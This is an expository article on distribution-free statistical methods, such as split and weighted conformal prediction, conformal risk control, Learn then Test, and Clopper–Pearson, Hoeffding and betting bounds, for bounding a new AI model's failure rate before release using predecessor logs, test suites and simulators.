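# Statistical bounds on a new AI model's behaviour from predecessor logs and imperfect simulators

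## What is bounded, and from which data

A developer about to replace a deployed AI assistant with a newer model has no record of the new model in use. It has logs of conversations with the current assistant, a suite of test questions, and perhaps a simulator, which stands in for part of the deployment environment (physics software, for example, or a second language model that plays the user). The developer has to use this material to judge how often the new model will fail after release. Statisticians can turn such data into a bound, such as "at most 3 responses in 100 will be failures", with a stated chance of being wrong. Many of their methods are distribution-free, which means roughly that they work whatever distribution the data come from. The best known, conformal prediction, uses past errors to set a range for the next outcome.

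The candidate is the new model, and a predecessor is an earlier deployed model that supplies logs or measured failure rates. Every bound on a candidate requires an assumption that links the available data to a future deployment. The methods differ mostly in which assumption they make and how much data they need.

### The failure rate

The context is everything the model receives before it responds, including the conversation so far, the instructions, any files, and the results of tools such as web search. The response is the text the model writes or the action it takes, such as running a command. A grader, who may be a person or another model, then gives the response a loss from 0 to 1, usually 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else. The developer decides what counts as a failure, such as an invented citation or a file deleted without permission, and each definition has its own failure rate.

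The failure rate is the average loss over deployment contexts and over the candidate's responses to them:

$$R = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim M(X)}\big[\ell(X,Y)\big]\Big]$$

Here $X$ is a context from the deployment mix $D$, $Y$ is a response that the candidate $M$ gives to it, and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner average is needed because a language model's output is partly random, so $M$ can respond well to a context on one run and fail on the next.

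Take a model that fails on 2% of its responses to every context, and another that always fails on 2% of contexts and never on the rest. Both have $R = 0.02$, but they call for different test plans. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as draws from a larger unseen population and splits the variance of a measured average accordingly. With $n$ contexts and $K$ responses to each, the variance is

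$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}\big(p(X)\big) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma^2(X)\big]}{K}\right)$$

where $p(x)$ is the average loss at context $x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the loss there. For the model that fails evenly, all the variance sits in the right-hand term, and ten responses per context cut it tenfold. For the model with a few hopeless contexts it all sits in the left-hand term, and extra responses gain nothing. Real models fall somewhere between. In Miller's own example, where question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, and no number of answers cuts it by more than two thirds. So a thousand responses to ten contexts are usually worth much less than a thousand responses to a thousand contexts.

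The mix $D$ needs careful definition because it consists of future contexts, which the candidate helps to create. Every context after the opening turn of a conversation includes the candidate's own earlier responses. The developer must also decide whether to average over responses or conversations, since a bound on the failure rate per response is not a bound on the rate per conversation. If one response in 1,000 fails and failures are independent, about 2% of conversations with 20 responses each will contain at least one failure.

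A score on a test suite is another quantity. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two measures that evaluators tend to report as one: accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions, and accuracy over the wider population of similar questions. *New Report*, the announcement of that work by NIST, the US standards institute, notes that two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, because the interval for the wider population has to allow for which questions happened to be in the benchmark. The wider population also differs from the mix of requests an assistant receives in deployment. Users send half-finished spreadsheets and questions about their landlord, and few benchmarks include such items.

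### How the data can differ from the target

The contexts in the data may differ from those in deployment, a difference called an input shift. Suppose coding requests make up 20% of the logs and 50% of the traffic after launch, and the candidate fails on 5% of them and on 1% of everything else. Its failure rate is then 1.8% on the mix in the logs and 3.0% on the mix in deployment, although the model is the same. Statisticians call an input shift covariate shift when, as here, the outcomes for a given input stay the same. Test suites have a deliberate input shift, because their designers choose questions for difficulty or severity.

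Logs record the predecessor's responses, and the candidate might do better or worse with the same requests. A developer can address this by replay, which means giving the candidate contexts from the predecessor's logs and generating new responses. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this with ChatGPT conversations at OpenAI.

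The simulated environment may not match the real one. If an imitation search tool never times out, the test can't reveal whether the candidate mishandles timeouts, and an imitation user may be more patient than a real one. This matters most for models that act through tools over many steps, since one wrong tool result can affect every later step.

Lastly, the grader may err, and when failures are uncommon, even small errors can badly distort the measured failure rate. If 1% of responses are failures, and the grader catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of the sound responses, it will flag 2.93% of all responses. The overestimate comes from the sound responses flagged by mistake, because sound responses are so much more common than failures. More data would make the estimate of 2.93% more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

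Logs record real users and real tools, but the responses are the predecessor's and the contexts may be outdated. Test suites and simulators run the candidate itself, but on contexts that somebody chose or invented, and often in an imitation environment. The grader can err on data from any of these sources. Errors can also cancel, so that a test suite that is too hard and a grader that is too lenient produce the right rate by luck, but they may not cancel for the next model.

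### Exchangeability

Most of the bounds start from an ideal setting in which none of these differences exists. A developer computes a bound from calibration data, which are cases with known outcomes, and the bound is about one or more new cases. The ideal is usually stated as the assumption that the calibration and new cases together are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order does not change their joint distribution.

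A more familiar assumption is that cases are independent and identically distributed, meaning that none affects any other and all come from the same distribution. Such cases are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. If someone draws two marbles from an urn of two red and eight green, without putting the first one back, the chance of red then green is 2/10 × 8/9, or 16/90, and the chance of green then red is 8/10 × 2/9, also 16/90. The order makes no difference, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because drawing a red marble first lowers the chance that the second is red from 1/5 to 1/9. Conversations that a developer picks at random from an archive, without repeats, are likewise exchangeable but not independent.

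Cases can also depend on each other because they share something unknown. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) gives an example with two coins, one that comes up heads 90% of the time and one that comes up tails 90% of the time. If someone tosses one of these coins twice, and it is equally likely to be either, the probability is 0.41 for two heads, 0.41 for two tails, and 0.09 for each mixed order. The two mixed orders are equally likely, so the tosses are exchangeable. But one head raises the chance of another from 0.5 to 0.82, since it is evidence about which coin was tossed. Similarly, for someone who doesn't know a model's failure rate, each observed failure makes the next one more likely. The tutorial cites de Finetti's theorem that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of sequences with independent cases. The theorem doesn't apply to the urn because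 the urn holds a finite number of marbles.

Shafer and Vovk also illustrate the assumption with a shaken bag of tiles, each with one case written on it. Under exchangeability, someone who sees all the tiles still has no information about their original order, so if the tiles read 4, 3, 4, 7 and 7, the chance that the last one was a 4 is exactly 2/5. Here, the bag would hold, say, a thousand logged cases from the predecessor and one case from the candidate. If the candidate writes longer answers, or its user mentions something that happened after the logs end, its tile is easy to pick out and the assumption fails. The assumption also fails if the candidate's case differs in a way nobody would notice.

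A grader that makes mistakes can still produce exchangeable labels if it makes the same kinds of mistake on the calibration data and in deployment. A bound computed from those labels is then valid for the rate at which the grader flags responses, but not for the rate of failures.

### Forecasts, bounds and predictions

Three statements about failures are easy to confuse, and an experiment that Shafer and Vovk use for another purpose can illustrate all three. In 1900, Emanuel Czuber's students repeatedly drew a ball from an urn that held six, numbered 1 to 6, and put it back each time. After every 100 draws, they recorded how often ball 1 had come up. If ball 1 stands for a failure, the urn is an assistant with a true failure rate of one in six, or 16.7%, and each count is the number of failures in a batch of 100 responses. The first 19 batches had 314 failures in 1,900 responses.

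A point forecast of the rate is a single number, here 314/1,900 or 16.5%. It is close to the true rate, but it doesn't include any measure of its error. Such forecasts for real models can have large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that one type of misbehaviour would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the measured rate after release was 35.2 per 100,000.

A confidence bound on the rate adds a margin and a stated error probability. The formula that Miller recommends takes the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and for Czuber's urn it gives an interval from 14.9% to 18.2% at 95% confidence. A developer who only worries about the rate being too high can put the whole 5% error allowance on that side and state that the rate is at most 17.9%. (The formula is an approximation for large samples and does badly when failures are very few.)

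A prediction about the next case bounds its outcome and involves the underlying rate only indirectly. Using a rule that R. A. Fisher published in 1935, Shafer and Vovk predict from the 19 batches that the twentieth will have between 10 and 23 failures, again at 95%. It had 16. This range is much wider than the interval for the rate because the number of failures varies by chance from batch to batch. With unlimited data, the interval for the rate would shrink to a single point, but the range for the next batch would still run from about 9 to 24. *Coverage Intervals* (Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo, 2021) gives another example, a reference sample of iron ore for which the interval for the iron content of one bottle is wider than the interval for the average of all bottles.

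The type of statement a developer needs depends on the decision. A developer who must keep failures below 1 in 1,000 over a month of traffic needs a bound on the failure rate. A prediction about a single pass-or-fail response is little help, because "the next response will be fine" is right 95% of the time even for a model that fails one time in twenty. Predictions about single responses are more useful when the outcome is a quantity, such as the amount of damage an error causes, or when a system must decide for each response whether to call in a person.

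In the last two statements, the 95% is a property of the procedure, as Stoudt and colleagues stress, and guarantees nothing about the single interval computed from the sample in hand. This property is usually called coverage: the probability, before anyone has seen the data, that the interval will contain the value it is meant to contain. Once the data are seen, the probability may be different. Shafer and Vovk point out that a valid method for predicting one of two labels will sometimes return both, which is certain to be right, and sometimes neither, which is certain to be wrong. Over many uses, the method is still right 95% of the time.

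### What "distribution-free" leaves in place

Fisher's rule assumes that the numbers follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), as Czuber's counts nearly do. The losses of AI models usually don't follow one, because most are 0 and a few are 1, and nobody knows beforehand how a subtler score will be distributed.

Exchangeability alone gives a usable prediction, without the bell curve. If all twenty of Czuber's batches are exchangeable, each is equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last count is strictly larger than all the others is at most 1 in 20. The largest of the first 19 counts was 22, so we can predict with at least 95% coverage that the twentieth will be no higher than 22. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) lists what this type of guarantee doesn't need: a formula for the distribution, a smooth distribution, a predictive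 model that fits well, or a large sample. If the model fits poorly, the prediction interval is wider but keeps its coverage.

Bounds on an average also require losses to have a ceiling, which the definition of loss sets at 1. A rare case missing from the sample can therefore change the average by no more than about its probability. Without a ceiling, a one-in-a-million disaster could be large enough to dominate the average and still not appear in the data.

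Even distribution-free methods need an assumption about how the cases were sampled. Suppose somebody had swapped one of the other balls for a second number 1 after the nineteenth batch. The true rate would then be one in three, the next batch would have about 33 failures, and the prediction of "no higher than 22" would come true about once in a hundred tries instead of 95 times. The nineteen recorded counts would be the same. A developer who replaces one model with another does much the same thing, except that the change may make failures rarer.

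## Distribution-free bounds when test and deployment cases match

The prediction that Czuber's twentieth count would be no higher than 22 is a small example of conformal prediction. Like the other bounds in this section, conformal prediction assumes that the calibration cases match the deployment cases. A developer can come close to meeting this assumption during a staged release by sending a random share of live traffic to the candidate, grading its responses, and using the grades to bound its behaviour on the rest of that traffic.

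### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the candidate writes code, and the developer cares about how many minutes a reviewer needs to repair each response. The developer has an estimator, a small model that reads a response and predicts the repair time. The score of a case is the actual repair time minus the predicted time. The developer wants to add a margin to the next prediction that is large enough that the actual time will rarely exceed the total.

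Take $n$ calibration scores and one new score, no two of them equal. If all $n+1$ are exchangeable, the new score, like Czuber's last count, is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, so each has probability $1/(n+1)$. For a chosen error rate $\alpha$, let

$$k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up, and use the $k$-th smallest calibration score as the margin. The new score is at or below this margin exactly when it is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. That has probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. Ties can only make it higher.

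With 99 cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is 90, so the margin is the 90th smallest score and the coverage is 90/100. If that score is 12 minutes and the estimator predicts 5 minutes for the next response, the developer can state a limit of 17 minutes with 90% coverage.

The same 99 cases are just enough for 99% coverage, with the largest score as the margin. With 98 cases, $k$ is still 99, but there is no 99th score, so the rule returns an infinite margin, which is valid but useless. The largest of the 98 scores would cover a new one with probability 98/99, slightly less than 99%.

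The method is called split conformal prediction because the developer must build the estimator from data separate from the calibration cases. An estimator usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so scores computed on the training cases would be too low. A subtler mistake, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, is to try two estimators on the calibration cases and keep the one with smaller errors. This makes the calibration scores too low compared with the score on a new case, so the guarantee no longer holds.

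### What the coverage is an average over

The 90% is marginal coverage, an average over both new cases and the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. But a developer draws only one calibration set and may use the resulting margin for millions of responses. The margin covers a fixed share of those responses, which the developer doesn't know and which may be below 90%.

If the cases are independent, come from one distribution and have no tied scores, the exact distribution of this realised coverage is known. For 99 cases and the 90th smallest score, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. The realised coverage is below 90% in 46% of calibration draws and below 85% in about 6%. With 999 cases, the standard deviation is a little under 0.01.

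A developer who wants more protection against an unlucky draw can use a higher rank, such as the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th. The realised coverage is then at least 90% in more than 97% of draws. This stronger guarantee requires independent cases. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that exchangeability is enough to guarantee average coverage, but doesn't ensure that the distribution of calibration scores approaches the true distribution as more scores arrive.

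Coverage averaged over new cases can also hide large differences between groups. If 80% of requests are routine and the margin covers 95% of them, it can cover only 70% of the rest and still have 90% coverage overall. If the developer has chosen the groups beforehand, it can calibrate each one separately, using that group's scores to set its margin. Each group then needs at least 9 cases for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%. Ten groups at 99% therefore need at least 990 cases instead of 99, and collecting enough cases for the rarest group may take a long time.

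Guaranteeing coverage within each group becomes impossible if the groups are made fine enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, so that none repeats exactly, a method that guarantees coverage for every input and every distribution must give prediction intervals of infinite expected length. Their proof alters the distribution by adding one input with a tiny probability, at which the outcome takes an extreme value. A sample of ordinary size would almost never include that input, so the data would look the same with or without the change. A method that must be right in both cases therefore has to allow for the extreme value, and the same argument applies to any other value and any other input. Text is not continuous, but few long conversations occur twice word for word, so a developer who wants a guarantee for each individual context has much the same problem.

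### Choosing a setting

Sometimes a developer can adjust the system to meet a target. Suppose a monitor rates every response for signs of harm, and the system withholds responses rated above a cutoff. The loss is 1 if a harmful response reaches the user and 0 otherwise. Lowering the cutoff withholds more responses, so it never increases the loss on any case.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the rank argument to this kind of problem. Let $\lambda$ be the setting, with larger values stricter, let $\hat R_n(\lambda)$ be the average loss on the $n$ calibration cases at that setting, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The rule is to use the loosest setting that satisfies

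$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The developer adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and requires the average loss to stay at or below the target. With 999 real cases, a target of 1% and losses of 0 or 1, the total loss across all 1,000 cases can be at most 10. The imaginary case contributes 1, so the developer picks the loosest cutoff that lets through at most 9 harmful responses.

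To see why this works, suppose the developer could also see the new case's loss at every setting, and picked the loosest setting at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. By exchangeability, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that setting is at most $\alpha$. The actual rule counts the new case's loss as the maximum possible, so its setting is never looser. Since stricter settings never increase the loss, the expected loss under the actual rule is also at most $\alpha$. If the loss is 1 when a prediction fails to cover the outcome and 0 otherwise, the procedure is split conformal prediction.

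The guarantee again holds only on average over calibration draws. In one of the paper's experiments, a model marked polyps in images of the gut, and the target was to miss no more than 10% of polyp pixels on average. The researchers calibrated on 1,000 images, measured the result on another 781, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. The missed share averaged 9.87% across the splits, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many of them.

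The rule also depends on the loss never rising as the setting gets stricter. If the developer also counts withholding a harmless response as a failure, a lower cutoff prevents some failures and causes others, and the last step of the proof no longer holds. For losses that can rise, the paper shows that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever the target. The paper's fix is to replace each loss with the worst loss at that setting or any stricter one. This is valid but would be useless here, because the strictest setting withholds everything, so every harmless response would count as a failure at every setting.

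*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this repair with a milder one that applies the same change to the average loss instead of to each case. The milder version gives a lower curve, but it compares that curve with the target without adding the imaginary extra case, and its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the choice of setting stable when one case is added or removed, and the second shows that this stability controls the expected loss. The expected loss can therefore still be controlled when the loss sometimes rises, if the choice of setting is stable for some other reason, but the developer has to show that it is.

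*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) avoids the restriction altogether by testing each possible setting separately. For each setting, the hypothesis is that its true failure rate exceeds $\alpha$. The developer computes a p-value, which is roughly the chance of seeing so few failures if the hypothesis were true, and certifies the setting if the p-value is small enough. Testing more settings creates more chances of a mistake, so the method limits the probability of certifying even one bad setting to $\delta$. The simplest way is to divide $\delta$ equally among the settings, so with 20 settings and $\delta = 5\%$, each p-value must be below 0.25%. A more efficient way is to start from the strictest setting, test each one at the full 5%, and stop at the first that can't be certified. The developer must fix the order without looking at the calibration data.

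With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration draw, every certified setting has a true failure rate of at most $\alpha$. The developer can then choose the most useful certified setting, even using the same data. However, the cases must be independent and from one distribution, and the method may certify nothing. It is also stricter than conformal risk control. With 999 cases, a 1% target and an exact test at the 5% level, a certified setting can let through at most 4 harmful responses, compared with 9 under conformal risk control. I expect most release decisions to need this second kind of guarantee, since a developer usually calibrates once.

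### A model with nothing to adjust

Often there is no setting left to choose. The developer has settled the model's weights, its instructions and the monitor's cutoff, and wants to know the failure rate of the result. Some losses never had a setting in the first place. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, give the example of a model that proposes proteins, where no threshold makes a given protein any easier to produce. (Their own method adjusts how far the new model may depart from an older, safe one.)

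Conformal risk control can't help with a frozen model because it relies on a safe fallback, which a frozen model doesn't have. If the calibration data look bad, the method switches to its strictest setting, such as withholding everything, where the loss is certain to be within the target.

With a single setting, Learn then Test reduces to one test of whether the failure rate exceeds $\alpha$. The developer can run that test for every value of $\alpha$, and the smallest value that passes is an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The procedure needs no correction for the number of tests, since the bound is too low only if the test at the true failure rate gives the wrong result.

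Different tests give different bounds. Suppose the candidate fails on 2 of 100 independent responses, the 30th and the 70th. Three methods give these upper bounds at 95% confidence:

| Method | Upper bound | Losses it accepts | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 6.2% | 0 or 1 only | fixed in advance |
| Betting, with an initial guess of 2% | 7.5% | anything from 0 to 1 | may depend on the results |
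| Hoeffding | 14.2% | anything from 0 to 1 | fixed in advance |

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses exact binomial probabilities. For two failures in a sample of 100, it gives a 95% upper bound of 6.2%, because a model with that true failure rate would show two or fewer failures in only 5% of such samples, and a model with a higher rate would do so less often. The usual standard-error formula gives a bound of 4.3% for the same data. This is too low, because a model with a true rate of 4.3% would show two or fewer failures in about 19% of such samples.

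The formula can do even worse on very small samples. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot task has a true success rate of 55%, but the first five attempts all fail. Five identical outcomes have a standard deviation of zero, so the textbook t-interval shrinks to the single value 0%.

Hoeffding's bound adds a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)/(2n)}$ to the observed average, which is 12.2 percentage points here. The margin depends only on the sample size and the confidence level. It has to be large enough for the most variable losses possible, such as when half the responses fail, so it is much larger than necessary when failures are uncommon. Unlike Clopper–Pearson, Hoeffding's bound also works with partial losses, such as a loss of 0.3 for a response with a minor error.

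### The betting bound

A betting bound also works with partial losses, but it is tighter when the variance is low. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) describe it in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* as a set of games, one for each possible failure rate.

Take the claim that the candidate's failure rate is 10% or more. A bettor who doubts this starts with a wealth of 1 and bets, before each response, that it will be sound. If $m$ is the claimed rate, $x_t$ the loss of response $t$, and $s_t$ the stake, the bettor's wealth changes as follows:

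$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + s_t\,(m - x_t)\big)$$

The stake must lie between 0 and $1/(1-m)$ so that the wealth never becomes negative. If the true rate is exactly $m$, the expected value of $m - x_t$ is zero and the bettor breaks even on average. If it is higher, the bettor loses on average. Large gains are therefore evidence that the true rate is lower than $m$.

The stake can depend on all earlier outcomes but not on the outcome being bet on. Otherwise, the bettor could bet only on responses already known to be sound and would get rich even if the claim were true.

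If the bettor expects a failure rate of $q$, wealth grows fastest in the long run with a stake of $(m-q)/(m(1-m))$. This stake multiplies the wealth by $(1-q)/(1-m)$ after each sound response and by $q/m$ after each failure. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) identifies these likelihood ratios as the best bets whenever both the claim and the alternative are single distributions.

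Suppose we guess $q = 2\%$ from the predecessor's record. Each sound response then multiplies the wealth in the bet against the 10% claim by 1.089, and each failure multiplies it by 0.2. The bet is fair if the claim is exactly true, because $0.9 \times 1.089 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 1$. In the sample above, the wealth reaches 11.8 after 29 sound responses, drops to 2.4 with the first failure, and passes 20 at the 56th response.

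At that point, the developer can reject the claim at 95% confidence because of Ville's inequality, which states that a bettor who starts with 1 and can't go into debt has a probability of at most $\alpha$ of ever reaching $1/\alpha$ in a fair or unfavourable game. To see why, suppose the bettor stops on reaching 20. The average final wealth can't be more than 1, since no bet was favourable. If the bettor reached 20 with a probability above 1/20, those cases alone would bring the average above 1.

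To turn this into a bound, the developer plays the same game against every possible rate and excludes each rate whose game has ever reached 20. The bound is the lowest rate above which every rate is excluded. It is wrong only if the game against the true rate ever reaches 20, and the probability of that is at most 5%. In the example, the bound is 11.0% after 50 responses and 7.5% after 100.

The initial guess affects how tight the bound is but not whether it is valid. With a guess of 0.5%, the bound after 100 responses would be 8.7%, because the bettor would lose much more on each failure. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas adjust the stakes to the average and variance of the losses so far, rather than relying on one guess. In their simulations with partial losses, their intervals were narrower than both Hoeffding's and those from a common alternative that estimates the variance from the data.

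### Looking at the data early

Ville's inequality applies to the whole game, so the developer can recompute the bound after every response, stop as soon as the bound is low enough, or continue past the planned end of the test. Statisticians call such a bound anytime-valid.

Clopper–Pearson and Hoeffding bounds don't allow a developer to check the results repeatedly and stop once the bound is low enough. Suppose a developer wants a Clopper–Pearson bound below 6.2%, and the candidate's true failure rate is 6.2%. If the developer checks only once, after 100 responses, the chance of wrongly getting such a bound is about 4.9%. If the developer also checks after 50 responses and stops there when none has failed, the chance rises to 7.3%, and more checks would raise it further.

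Ramdas and colleagues cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to checking whether their results were significant before deciding whether to collect more data. Developers have similar reasons to check early, since grading is expensive and a release date may depend on the result. The difference between 6.2% and 7.5% in the example is roughly how much the bound loosens to allow early checks. A developer who really will grade exactly 100 responses and stop is better off with the tighter bound.

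Waudby-Smith and Ramdas's betting bound assumes only that each loss lies between 0 and 1 and has the same expected value given all the losses before it, which is a weaker condition than independence. They also have a version for random draws without replacement from a fixed list, which suits a developer who grades part of an archive and wants to bound the average loss over all of it. Neither version allows the expected loss to change. If coding requests become more common halfway through the test, or after it, the wealth can still be calculated correctly, but the bound no longer applies to the traffic that the candidate will face.

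## Correcting and limiting the effect of input shift

A developer sometimes knows in advance how the traffic will change. Suppose 90% of the contexts in the logs are chats and 10% are agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with tools. The candidate has new agent features, so the developer expects an even split after launch. If the candidate fails on 0.1% of chats and 2% of agent tasks, its failure rate is 0.29% on the mix in the logs and 1.05% on the mix in deployment. Testing it on 10,000 contexts from the logs would give a precise estimate of 0.29%, which is far below the failure rate in deployment.

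Weighting each case by its likelihood ratio, its probability in deployment divided by its probability in the logs, corrects for the shift. Chats make up 90% of the logs and 50% of deployment, so each chat gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each agent task gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. If the test covers 9,000 chats with 9 failures and 1,000 agent tasks with 20 failures, the weighted number of failures is 9 × 0.56 + 20 × 5, or about 105. Dividing by the 10,000 cases gives an estimated deployment failure rate of 1.05%.

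### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) uses the same weights to predict the next case. Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that the new score is equally likely to take any rank, which is no longer true after the shift. In the shaken bag of tiles, any given agent task is now nine times as likely as any given chat to be the last tile, because their weights are 5 and 0.56.

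Let $w(x)$ be the likelihood ratio of context $x$. With $n$ calibration cases and a new context $x$, calibration case $i$ gets the share $p_i$ and the new case gets the share $p_{n+1}$:

$$p_i = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_{n+1} = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w(X_j) + w(x)}$$

The developer sorts the calibration scores and adds up their shares, starting from the lowest score. The margin is the score at which the total reaches $1-\alpha$. The new case's score is unknown, so the method places its share at infinity, the worst possible value. If the calibration shares add up to less than $1-\alpha$, the margin is infinite. When all the weights are equal, every share is $1/(n+1)$ and the method is ordinary split conformal prediction.

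If 90 of 100 repair-time scores come from chats and 10 from agent tasks, and agent tasks always score higher, the ordinary 90% margin is the 91st smallest score, which is the lowest agent score. A new agent task has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring no higher than that. The margin therefore covers about 91% of cases on the mix in the logs but only 55% on an even split. Weighting the scores to match an even split raises the margin to the second-highest agent score. This covers all chats and 9 in 11 agent tasks, or about 91% of cases on an even split.

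The share at infinity also limits the coverage that a small sample can support with a finite margin. For a new agent task, this share is 5/105, or 4.8%, compared with 1/101, or about 1%, without weights. These 100 cases therefore can't give a finite margin with 96% coverage for an agent task, however low their scores are.

### What has to stay the same

The method guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ at any sample size, provided that the candidate is as likely to fail on a given context after launch as it was in the test. A change of model breaks this condition, so weighting a predecessor's results doesn't extend the guarantee to the candidate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general version that also allows outcomes for a given context to change, but the developer must know how much more or less probable each pair of context and outcome has become. Estimating that would generally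 require outcomes from deployment, which don't exist before release.

The weights of 0.56 and 5 depend only on a context's category, so they also require the chats in deployment to resemble the chats in the logs, and likewise for agent tasks. If users bring longer agent tasks after launch and the candidate fails on 4% of them, its true failure rate is 2.05%, but the weighted estimate is still 1.05%.

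Tibshirani and colleagues describe such cases as a chain in which a simple cause affects a complicated input, which affects the outcome. In their example, the cause is a person's ancestry, the input is a large set of genetic measurements, and the outcome is life expectancy. If only the distribution of the cause changes, the method requires only the likelihood ratio of the cause, which is much easier to estimate than the ratio for the whole input. They also imagine a hospital that reports what fraction of its patients have a sensitive trait without revealing which patients have it. A company that plans to use the candidate could similarly report what share of its requests will be agent tasks without showing the developer any requests.

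### The cost in sample size

A weighted sample carries less information than an unweighted one of the same size, because a few heavy cases dominate the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(X_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(X_i)^2}$$

In the example, the weights of the 10,000 cases sum to 10,000 and their squares sum to about 27,800, so the effective sample size is about 3,600.

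Tibshirani and colleagues tested the weights on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, each recorded with five properties such as the angle of the wing. They split the data at random 5,000 times and each time drew a test set in which some kinds of measurement were more common than in the calibration data. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases on average. With the true weights, average coverage rose to 90.8%, but it varied more from one split to the next. When they ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, using only as many calibration cases as the effective sample size, coverage varied by almost the same amount as it had with the weights.

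The formula is a heuristic that uses only the weights, and it can overstate the precision of an estimated failure rate. In the example, nearly all the weighted failures come from the 1,000 agent tasks. The weighted failure rate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, which is what about 2,100 cases from the deployment mix would give, not the 3,600 the formula implies.

A confidence bound must also account for the weights. The weighted loss of a single response can be as high as 5, so Hoeffding's margin is five times as large as it would be without weights, or 6.1 percentage points for 10,000 cases. With only two categories, bounding each one separately gives a much tighter result. Clopper–Pearson bounds at 97.5% confidence are 0.19% for the chats and 3.07% for the agent tasks. Their average, 1.63%, is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate in deployment.

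The developer can sometimes avoid the loss of information altogether. If the logs are large and grading is the main expense, the developer can pick 5,000 chats and 5,000 agent tasks for the test instead of drawing 10,000 contexts at random, which makes every weight 1.

### Estimating the weights

Developers usually have to estimate the likelihood ratios, commonly by training a classifier to tell logged contexts from deployment contexts. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a context probability $\hat p$ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. The developer needs a sample of deployment contexts but doesn't have to grade them. Before release, the best substitutes are the predecessor's most recent traffic and contexts from a small trial.

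On the aircraft data, Tibshirani and colleagues got an average coverage of 91.0% with estimated weights, whether the classifier was a logistic regression or a random forest. The test was easy because there were only five input variables and logistic regression has exactly the right form for the shift they had created. Even so, in about 2% of cases the random forest gave a probability of exactly 1, which means an infinite weight. The researchers had to limit its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, which capped the weights at 99.

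Conversations are harder because they contain so many clues to how recent they are. A good classifier might recognise a recent conversation from a single mention of a new phone, which would make the weights extreme and the effective sample size tiny, even if the phone has nothing to do with whether the candidate fails. The developer can instead give the classifier only broad features, such as task type, conversation length and available tools. But if an omitted detail does affect failures, the weights no longer correct for it.

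The developer can also allow for uncertainty in the weights by using a range of them. In an exercise set by Angelopoulos and colleagues, the developer computes the margin for every plausible likelihood ratio and keeps the largest. Coverage is then guaranteed if the true ratio is among them. In the example, if agent tasks might make up 40% to 70% of traffic, the failure rate is between 0.86% and 1.43%, and the developer should plan for 1.43%. If the range includes every possible ratio, however, the guarantee has to hold for each individual context, which in general makes the prediction intervals too wide to be useful.

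Researchers have also used the weights for other kinds of prediction. Prinster, Liu and Saria (2022), in *JAWS*, bound the probability that an error exceeds a chosen limit. Their example is a radiation dose that must be within about 10% of the best dose. A developer could likewise ask how likely the next response is to take more than 30 minutes to repair. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift*, use the weights to predict a whole distribution of outcomes. Their simulations suggest that these distributions are well calibrated, but they leave this as a conjecture.

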